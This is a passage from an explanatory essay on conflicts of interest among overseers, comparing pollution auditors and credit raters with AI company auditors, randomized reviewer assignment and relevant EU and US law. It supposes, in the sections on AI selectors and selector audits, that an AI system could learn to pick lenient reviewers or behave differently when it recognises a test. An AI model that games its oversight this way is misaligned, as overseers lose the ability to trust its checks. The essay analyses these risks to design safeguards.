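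No lawyer had picked these experts for their opinions, so shopping for a sympathetic expert can't explain the gap. Some of them may have hoped for more work from the same client. Others may have felt loyal to their side, or read the file with that side's argument in mind. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but the difference matters because a guaranteed income would remove only the first.

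Some psychologists think money isn't the only cause of bias. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors closely involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try. The results from Gujarat are more hopeful, since the same audit firms reported quite differently once the factory had no control over their work or pay. But measuring the chemicals in a pipe leaves less room for unconscious bias than judging how dangerous a person is.

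### Credit ratings

Companies that issue bonds often pay the agencies that rate how safe the bonds are. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Issuers paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This wasn't an experiment, and companies that bring an agency a lot of business may also be harder to rate.

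Another study they cite examined one agency's ratings of bundles of debt before the financial crisis. The team that monitored these securities internally was more accurate than the business-oriented team that produced the ratings clients paid for, and the difference between the two teams' estimates predicted later downgrades.

### AI companies and their auditors

The companies that make the most advanced AI systems are about to hire their own auditors. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord had no dates at first. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to Stan (2026) in *White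 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

By the same date, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee meet to review whether the company is complying. The auditors' work has no deadline, so a company could meet the December date by signing a contract.

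Each company hires its own auditor, as in the usual arrangement in Gujarat. The commitments Stan lists contain no rules on who may act as an auditor, how the company pays them, how long they may stay, or when it may dismiss them. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026), an unsigned newsletter article, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already pay outside evaluators to inspect their models. Companies in the United States also hire their own financial auditors, but Duflo and colleagues note that since 2002 a separate nonprofit corporation has decided who may audit public companies, and it can investigate and fine auditors.

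Some auditors want rules for their own profession. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the gap a giant loophole and asks who will audit the AI auditors. A technology auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both have an interest in the outcome. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and strict entry rules would keep out some of its competitors. Still, undercutting did happen in Gujarat, where the going price of an audit fell below the cost of taking the measurements.

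The small number of clients could make independence harder. An auditor with 400 equally valuable clients loses 0.25% of its income when one leaves, while an auditor whose only clients were the six signatories would lose about 17%. If the pattern in credit ratings carries over, the second auditor would be under much more pressure. However, large accounting firms could take on this work alongside thousands of other clients.

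The companies may also end up with a shared standards body. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The talks followed an essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body similar to FINRA. FINRA's own arbitration system drew names at random from a common roster, and outside accountants verified the draw, but the firms still got friendlier arbitrators because they could strike the others. A standards body that approved a list of AI auditors but let each company choose from it could have the same weakness.

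These are all inferences from other professions. Most of the companies' new audits have not started yet, and nobody has measured whether an AI company's auditors become more lenient to keep its business.

### How far the comparison holds

A factory that hires its own auditor closely resembles an AI company that does the same, but it is less like an AI system that chooses its own overseers. The factory saves money when the auditor reports a low number, whereas the AI system pays no fees or fines.

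The selector's operator does have something to lose when a strict reviewer delays a launch, and training could make the selector prefer lenient reviewers without anyone asking for it. If developers reward a model when managers are happy with the reviewers it chose, and managers are happiest with reviewers who cause no delays, the model would learn to choose those reviewers. None of the studies of human experts tested this argument about training.

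An AI system would also have much better information than the brokerage firms. The arbitrator in an average case had heard 11 arbitrations, only 4 of them disputes between customers and advisers. A system that assigns work to reviewers could record thousands of decisions by each reviewer.

Suppose one reviewer approves 90% of an AI system's answers and another approves 86% of similar ones. After 20 reviews each, luck alone would typically shift that gap by about 10 points, so nobody could tell who was more lenient. The typical shift would fall to about 1 point after 2,000 reviews each, making the difference obvious. With that many reviews, a selector that preferred lenient reviewers could find them far more reliably than a brokerage firm finds friendly arbitrators.

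The same records could also reveal who is strict, so they are dangerous mainly when only one side has them. In the arbitration model, if customers knew as much as the firms, awards would average about 60% of the claim, almost the same as if nobody chose the arbitrator. In most reviews of AI systems, the patients or customers who would be harmed by a missed fault don't get a list of reviewers from which they can strike names.

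The comparison with Gujarat's pollution auditors is weaker when a developer pays people to find faults it can fix, because the developer benefits from an accurate report. The Gujarat factories gained nothing from a true report that they were breaking the law. The comparison is stronger when the report goes to someone who can punish or delay the developer, such as a regulator.

It also matters whether anyone can check the judgement afterwards. In Gujarat, somebody else could return to the same pipe ten days later and measure the same chemicals. Nobody has an agreed way to measure whether an AI system is safe enough to release, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Forensic experts favoured their side more on the more subjective test. If AI auditors are similar, they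 would be more lenient when judging overall safety than when counting how many planted faults they caught.

Reputation and professional duty also restrain experts. In the arbitration model, a sense of fairness kept the average arbitrator within 3.5 points of what they believed was right, although self-interest alone would have pushed awards as low as possible. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat's corrupted market. They think reputation works better where a few large firms dominate, but say recent American history shows it isn't enough without a regulator.

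These restraints probably work better for some overseers of AI than for others. A radiologist who checks an AI system's scans can lose their licence and has a duty to the patient. Someone who grades chatbot answers through an online platform may have no licence and no such duty, and if the grades are too generous, the public will never learn who gave them.

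## Safeguards and existing law

Many people who check AI systems have no professional licence to lose, so their honesty depends heavily on how companies hire and pay them. Democracies face a similar problem with officials, so they limit terms, divide powers and let courts overturn decisions instead of relying on every official being honest. Political theorists call this institutionalised distrust, the idea that people can reasonably trust a system if it still works when some of its members are incompetent or selfish. Companies can apply the same principle to overseers and to the software that selects them.

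### Separating the selector from the system under review

Suppose a hospital uses software to read scans, and the software's maker also supplies the tool that picks radiologists to check the results. To stop the maker from favouring radiologists who rarely dispute its software's results, the hospital could have its medical board write the selection criteria, use another company's tool to apply them, and pay the radiologists from a budget that the maker can't influence.

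This takes staff time, and the board may know less than the maker about the software's common mistakes. The maker also keeps a lot of influence over who gets the job if the board judges radiologists by the maker's own logs of how fast they worked and how often they disagreed with the software.

A fixed term with no renewal removes one reward for leniency, because the radiologist can't get the same job again. However, limits on repeat audits didn't keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest, and they may work even less well when an AI system chooses the expert. If ten hospitals use the same supplier's ranking, a radiologist who moves to a new hospital every two years keeps the same score. Short terms also waste experience, because someone who needs six months to learn a system spends a quarter of a two-year term learning it, but only a tenth of a five-year term.

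Panels limit the damage one bad overseer can do, but how well they work depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each catches 80% of faulty answers but wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If any one of them can block an answer, the panel catches 99.2% of the faulty answers and blocks 27.1% of the sound ones. If blocking takes two votes, the panel catches 89.6% of the faulty answers and blocks only 2.8% of the sound ones. A company that wants to avoid delays could choose the majority rule and still truthfully say that three people checked every answer.

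### How software matches papers to reviewers

A company can also reduce the selector's influence by choosing at random from a pool of qualified people. Academic peer review is a practical example, because large AI conferences already use software to pick experts by their publications. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such conference matched 22,495 papers to a pool of 24,854 reviewers.

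The software gives every pair of paper and reviewer a similarity score, which estimates how well the reviewer knows the subject. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024), in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, explain a widely used version. A language model turns the title and abstract of each paper into a list of 768 numbers, called a vector, so that papers on related subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. The software then compares the submitted paper *p* with each of the reviewer's own papers *q*:

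similarity of *p* and *q* = (**v**ₚ · **v**_q) ÷ (length of **v**ₚ × length of **v**_q)

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. For the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. The reviewer's score for the submission is either the average or the highest similarity between the submission and the reviewer's papers, usually the ten most recent.

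Many conferences also let reviewers bid for the papers they want. AAAI 2026 raised the text score to a power that depended on the bid: 0.25 for "eager", 1 for no bid and 20 for "not willing". A reviewer with a text score of 0.8 gets 0.95 if eager, 0.8 without a bid and 0.01 if unwilling. An eager reviewer with a text score of 0.6 gets 0.88 and overtakes the better-qualified reviewer who didn't bid. The software then looks for the set of assignments with the highest total score, while giving each paper enough reviewers and no reviewer too many papers.

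Reviewers can manipulate the score by bidding for a friend's paper to praise it or for a rival's to get it rejected. In December 2024, Hsieh and colleagues showed that people could also game the text matching. The conference platform then added safeguards, which a major AI conference has since used. Even when everyone is honest, the score can be wrong because it measures whether someone has written about a subject, not whether they review carefully.

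### Random choice with a cap

Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, proposed limiting the chance of any particular pairing. Their software chooses a probability *F* for each pair of reviewer *r* and paper *p*, given the similarity score *S*, so as to

maximise the sum of *S*ᵣₚ × *F*ᵣₚ over all pairs,

subject to these conditions:

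- The probabilities for each paper add up to the number of reviewers it needs.
- The probabilities for each reviewer add up to no more than the number of papers that person can take.
- No probability is higher than a cap *Q*, which the organisers set.

The software then turns the probabilities into assignments. Drawing each pairing separately could give one paper five reviewers and another none, so the software finds a loop of undecided pairings and shifts probability around it until at least one pairing becomes certain or impossible. It repeats this until it has settled every pairing. It picks the direction of each shift at random, with odds that keep every pairing's overall probability the same. With two reviewers, two papers and a 50% chance for each pairing, this amounts to tossing one coin to decide who gets which paper.

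Suppose a company needs one expert and has four candidates with scores of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88.

| Cap on each expert's chance | Who can get the job | Average score | Share of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Only the top expert | 0.95 | 100% |
| 50% | The top two, with equal chances | 0.935 | 98% |
| 25% | All four, with equal chances | 0.9125 | 96% |

If the top expert had gamed the score, the 25% cap would cut that person's chance of getting the job from 100% to 25%. If their true score were only 0.50, the average true quality of the company's choice would rise from 0.50 to 0.80. But choosing at random lowers average quality much more when good candidates are scarce. With scores of 0.95, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50, giving each candidate an equal chance would yield an average score only 72% as high as the best.

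Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on reconstructed data from ICLR 2018, an AI conference with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. With a 50% cap, the assignments kept 90.8% of the best possible total score. In a simulation, a reviewer ranked eighth for a paper on text similarity never got it without bidding, but under the usual system could guarantee getting it by bidding dishonestly. The cap cut that chance to 50%. The method also lets a conference publish its scores and software without revealing who reviewed which paper. An AI company could likewise publish how it selects overseers without revealing who would get the next job.

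It doesn't stop reviewers from making a corrupt deal after they have received each other's papers. No one can measure how much cheating it prevents at a real conference, because no one knows who was trying to cheat.

### Random assignment at real conferences

Conferences have since adopted the method. A workshop on data privacy used a 50% cap in 2021, and AAAI used a 52% cap in 2022 when it assigned 8,450 papers to 3,145 senior reviewers. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) found in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* that randomness had reduced review quality only slightly. They measured quality by reviewers' self-reported expertise and confidence, so a reviewer who was confident but wrong would still have been rated highly.

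Randomness also made it possible to evaluate other selection rules without using them. Suppose the current rule gives an expert a 25% chance of a job, and a proposed rule would give the same expert 50%. If the expert gets the job, an analyst counts the result twice. Adding up thousands of these weighted results gives an estimate of how the proposed rule would have performed. At the workshop, these estimates suggested that relying more on text similarity and less on bids would have produced more expert reviews. The method provides little information about pairings that the current rule never makes, unless the analyst adds assumptions.

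NeurIPS, another large AI conference, introduced random assignment in 2024 and kept about 98% of the best possible total score, according to Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024), who helped to run it. The organisers cautiously capped a reviewer's chance of getting any particular paper at 90%. On average, the likeliest reviewer for a paper still had an 86% chance of getting it, so a cheat who had become the likeliest reviewer for a paper would usually have been assigned it. NeurIPS used randomised matching again in 2025.

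The AAAI 2026 software kept 97.2% of the best score in its main round. The usual method would have produced 950 cases in which two reviewers had bid for each other's papers and got them. The new software produced none, and it cut pairs of past co-authors reviewing the same paper from 1,028 to 158. When the organisers removed a specific penalty for paper swaps in a test, 197 swaps came back, so randomness alone doesn't explain their elimination. Conferences seem to do best by directly penalising the kinds of collusion they fear and using randomness against the kinds they haven't thought of.

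A company hiring overseers by random draw could repeat the draw until it liked the result. An expert with a one in four chance of selection has a 76% chance of being picked at least once in five draws, so someone outside the company needs to run or record the draw. The candidates also have to be real. Jecmen and colleagues note that authors have invented reviewers to get a favourable review, and if three of four candidates are fake, a draw with equal odds will pick a fake one three times out of four.

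Random choice seems better suited to overseers than to most other experts. A patient who asks for the best surgeon wouldn't want the fourth best, even one who scored 96% as high. But a company checking an AI system will need hundreds of judgements, so it can accept a slightly lower average to get reviewers who don't have to please anyone to be hired again.

### Reserving work for newcomers

Random selection only helps people who are in the pool. At NeurIPS 2024, some reviewers got one paper or none. Xu, Fang and colleagues found that most of them had no past work on the conference platform or hadn't bid on papers, so the software had little to match them on. Randomness spread the work a little more evenly, but it couldn't make up for missing records.

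A selector could reserve a share of jobs for people without a record. In the earlier translator example, giving newcomers one job in ten would lower the overall share of acceptable work only from 90% to 89.45%. A platform could offer a discount or a free correction to clients who get a newcomer.

Pairing a newcomer with an experienced colleague reduces the risk. Many conferences assign senior reviewers first, so that every paper has at least one, and then fill the other places with junior reviewers. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with software that rewards including a senior reviewer but does not require it. On one simulated dataset, assigning senior reviewers first raised the seniority measure from 0.815 to its maximum of 1, meaning every paper had a senior reviewer, and lowered the total match score by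 only 0.2%. An AI company could do the same with overseers, though a newcomer who knows that a senior colleague will check the same answer may be less careful.

Reserved work may matter more as AI systems improve. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee AI by doing the work themselves, and that AI is now taking over that work. A young radiologist who never reads a scan alone may not be able to tell when the software is wrong. If this is right, a company that hires only experienced overseers will eventually run out of them.

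A platform could easily meet a quota for newcomers by giving them only trivial jobs, which would teach them little and wouldn't help them get better ones. Cheats could also open new accounts to claim the reserved work. If 500 honest newcomers were competing for 100 jobs and one person added 500 fake accounts, a random draw with equal odds would give that person about half the jobs.

### Credentials and lasting identities

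To stop this, a platform has to check that each account belongs to a different real person and that people hold the qualifications they claim. A medical board could issue a doctor with a digital licence with the board's cryptographic signature. The agent would check the signature, confirm that the board hadn't withdrawn the licence, and ask the doctor to prove control of a private key linked to it. An impostor who copied the licence number couldn't pass the last step without the key.

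A signature shows who issued a document but doesn't show whether the issuer was careful, so a dishonest training company could sign worthless certificates. A real expert could also rent out an account and let someone else do the work. Checks before each important job would catch some of this, but they would also increase surveillance.

A lasting identity makes it harder for people to escape bad reviews by starting again under a new name. But it can also tie them to one early mistake for their whole career, and it shuts out capable people who lack the right documents. An overseer who exposes a dangerous fault might want to keep their name from future clients. A trusted issuer could confirm that each account belongs to a different person without giving the platform any names, although the issuer would then hold very sensitive information. Results could also count for less as they age, so that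 a bad year eventually stops mattering.

A lasting record is more useful if it shows what kind of work it covers and who checked the results. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose such records for AI agents that do software work. In their example, agent α has done 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate according to automated tests. Agent β has done fewer tasks, but they include 30 security audits with an 85% success rate according to expert reviewers. A single overall score would probably favour α for a security audit, while separate records for each kind of work favour β. *AgentReputation* also suggests deposits, demonstration tasks or initial low-risk work for newcomers.

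The design is for software, and nobody has tested it yet. If it were applied to human testers, someone who is quick at routine checks could not get security work just by having a high average. But narrower categories have fewer jobs in each, so luck affects every score more.

### Scoring overseers by planted faults

Tests with planted faults could replace approvals as the basis for rehiring overseers. A simple score is the share of planted faults a reviewer catches minus the share of sound answers the reviewer rejects. In the table, one in ten answers in ordinary work is faulty.

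| Reviewer | Planted faults caught | Sound answers rejected | Score | Answers approved in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Lenient | 50% | 2% | 48 | 93% |
| Careful | 90% | 5% | 85 | 87% |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

A selector that rewarded approvals would hire the reviewer who checks nothing, whereas the planted-fault score ranks the careful reviewer first. If missing a fault could kill someone, the company should weight missed faults more heavily than false alarms.

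Scoring reviewers precisely takes many tests. Suppose one reviewer catches 90% of faults and another catches 80%. If each is tested on 50 planted faults, luck typically shifts the measured gap by about 7 points, so the weaker reviewer could score higher. With 400 each, the typical shift falls to 2.5 points. But if one item in twenty is a planted fault, a reviewer has to check 8,000 items to see 400 of them. The company has to pay for that work and make sure that no planted fault ends up in the finished product.

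AI can help write the faults. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in scientific papers, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract a claim from a paper and then insert an error into the text, keeping only errors that passed several filters. The same approach could supply thousands of test cases for human reviewers, but an AI model may be poor at inventing the kinds of mistakes that AI models make but fail to detect. Real faults discovered later would be a useful addition.

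Reviewers will try to recognise the tests. If planted faults are always wrong dates, people will check dates and skim the rest. The company can also rig the tests by planting faults so obvious that all its reviewers get excellent scores. An outside body that wrote the tests would have less reason to make them easy.

### Repeated tests of the selector

Companies can also test the selector. The physician audit found the effects of names and list position by showing models thousands of invented profiles. The same method could show directly whether a selector prefers lenient overseers. Researchers would create pairs of reviewer profiles with equal planted-fault scores that differ only in how often the reviewer had blocked a product launch. If the selector kept choosing the reviewer who had blocked fewer launches, its operator should know about that preference.

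With five profiles per choice, as in the physician audit, researchers would need roughly 4,000 profiles of each kind, or about 1,600 choices, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.5 percentage points. An audit may be out of date once the model or the instructions change, but software can easily run a test of this size, so an operator could repeat it after each change.

An audit of the model alone can miss problems in the rest of the system. The model might treat all the profiles fairly while the search that supplies them leaves out most of the good candidates. A model might also recognise invented profiles and behave differently with real ones. Auditors should therefore compare the test results with records of whom the system chose, and the operator shouldn't pick those records.

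### European law

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are used to recruit or select people, evaluate workers, or assign tasks based on workers' behaviour. Developers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, but for recruitment software they assess their own compliance instead of hiring an outside body.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas confirms in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the new date covers employment. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Not every AI system used in employment is high-risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Software that does only a narrow preparatory task can be exempt,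 but not if it profiles people. Ranking people by their past performance generally counts as profiling.

Article 26 of the Act requires a company that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Under Article 14, the system's design must allow these people to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

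Neither article requires overseers to have an independent income or specifies who should choose them. A company could therefore let an AI system pick the competent people who check that same system. The selection tool would probably be a high-risk system too and need its own human overseers, but the Act wouldn't stop the tool from favouring lenient people as long as they were qualified.

The Act also addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Developers must make it possible for overseers to be aware of this bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They argue that by focusing on developers, the Act doesn't deal adequately with bias that comes from a system's design or from the conditions in which people use it. A reviewer with only a few seconds per answer may know about automation bias and still approve everything.

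The EU's Platform Work Directive gives some overseers stronger protection. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers platforms that organise paid work in the EU and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. The people who oversee those systems must have authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing their job. It is less clear how much this would help a freelance overseer who never gets another contract.

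The directive's rules on automated systems also protect freelancers who find work through a platform. Only a human can decide to suspend or close their accounts. Freelancers can also take their ratings elsewhere, which makes it easier for an honest expert to keep a track record. The directive doesn't cover sites that only display workers' profiles and leave everything else to the clients.

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, applies to freelancers as well as employees. It restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. When the law allows such decisions, people can usually demand that a human review them. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company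 that scores experts for others to hire. But a person who loses a single $50 job to an automated ranking would probably struggle to show a serious enough effect.

### US law

US law on automated hiring is developing through lawsuits over existing statutes. In Mobley v. Workday, the court ruled in July 2024 that a software supplier could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its tools, meaning that it acts on their behalf. Suppliers therefore can't assume that only the employer is responsible for a discriminatory shortlist.

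The collective action against Workday is based on a federal law against age discrimination that protects employees and job applicants but generally not independent contractors. Another federal law, Section 1981, bans racial discrimination in all contracts, including those for freelance work, but the person suing has to prove that the discrimination was intentional. That would be very hard if a model favoured some names by 2 or 3 percentage points and nobody had planned it.

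In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers credit reports and many of the background checks that employers buy. Eightfold's software scores candidates for employers, and the applicants argue that these scores are also consumer reports under the law. If they are right, employers would need a candidate's permission to obtain a score and would have to give the candidate a copy before using it to reject them. Candidates could also dispute mistakes in the information behind the score.

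Those rights would help an expert whose machine-readable track record is inaccurate. An anti-discrimination law helps only if the error is related to something like race or age, whereas the Fair Credit Reporting Act would let a tax adviser correct a false record of misconduct. But the Act's employment rules refer to evaluating someone "as an employee", and courts have disagreed about whether this covers independent contractors.

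New York City requires something like repeated testing of selectors. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. The audits compare results by sex, race and ethnicity. They don't have to test for age bias, and they wouldn't reveal a preference for lenient reviewers.

### Rules on fake reviews

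Other laws protect the information selectors read. Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned businesses from writing, buying or selling fake consumer reviews, including AI-generated ones. Each knowing violation can carry a penalty of more than $50,000. The rule also bans a business from presenting a review site it controls as independent. EU law has banned traders from posting or commissioning fake consumer reviews since 2022. Traders who say their reviews come from real customers must take reasonable steps to check.

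A dentist who buys five-star reviews breaks these rules whether a patient or an AI agent reads them. But the rules are mainly about consumers, so they fit less well when one company's agent reads another company's ratings of a software tester. They also don't address most milder forms of gaming, such as a lawyer having a model rewrite a truthful profile in a style that models rate more highly.

### An agent that hires a freelance expert

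The laws therefore apply very unevenly to an AI system that chooses a freelancer. The table compares a company whose agent hires a reviewer directly, a person who asks a chatbot to recommend a lawyer, and a platform whose software gives out jobs.

| Law | Company's agent hires a reviewer | Person asks a chatbot for a lawyer | Platform's software gives out jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Probably, if selecting people is one of the system's purposes | Generally not | Probably |
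| EU Platform Work Directive | No, unless the agent hires through a platform that the directive covers | No | Yes, if the platform organises work in the EU |
| EU privacy rule on automated decisions | Only if the effect on the reviewer is serious | Generally not, because the person makes the choice | Only if the effect on the worker is serious |
| US age discrimination law | Generally not | No | Only if the worker legally counts as an employee |
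| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Disputed | Probably not | Disputed |

The AI Act entry for the company's agent is uncertain because the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose. The relevant category includes access to self-employment, which suggests it isn't limited to ordinary jobs. But a general-purpose assistant that books travel, pays bills and occasionally hires a tester may not be a recruitment system when its developer sells it. A company that turns it into a recruitment system can take on the developer's legal duties.

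Whoever hires an expert has to pay them, but the expert can't sue an AI agent for the money. JURIST argues that the other party to the contract might be the agent's developer, the company that owns the account or the platform. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, already allows a person to make a contract with another party's software even if no human on the other side reviewed it. The expert could still have trouble finding out who that other party is.

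The reviewer's legal status depends partly on how closely the agent controls the work. Courts have disagreed about similar questions. JURIST contrasts the UK Supreme Court, which ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage, with an Amsterdam appeals court that reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. The more exactly software specifies a task, the stronger the case for treating the person as an employee. Reviewers need to use their own judgement for their checks to be useful, but that freedom could weaken their claim to an employee's legal protection.
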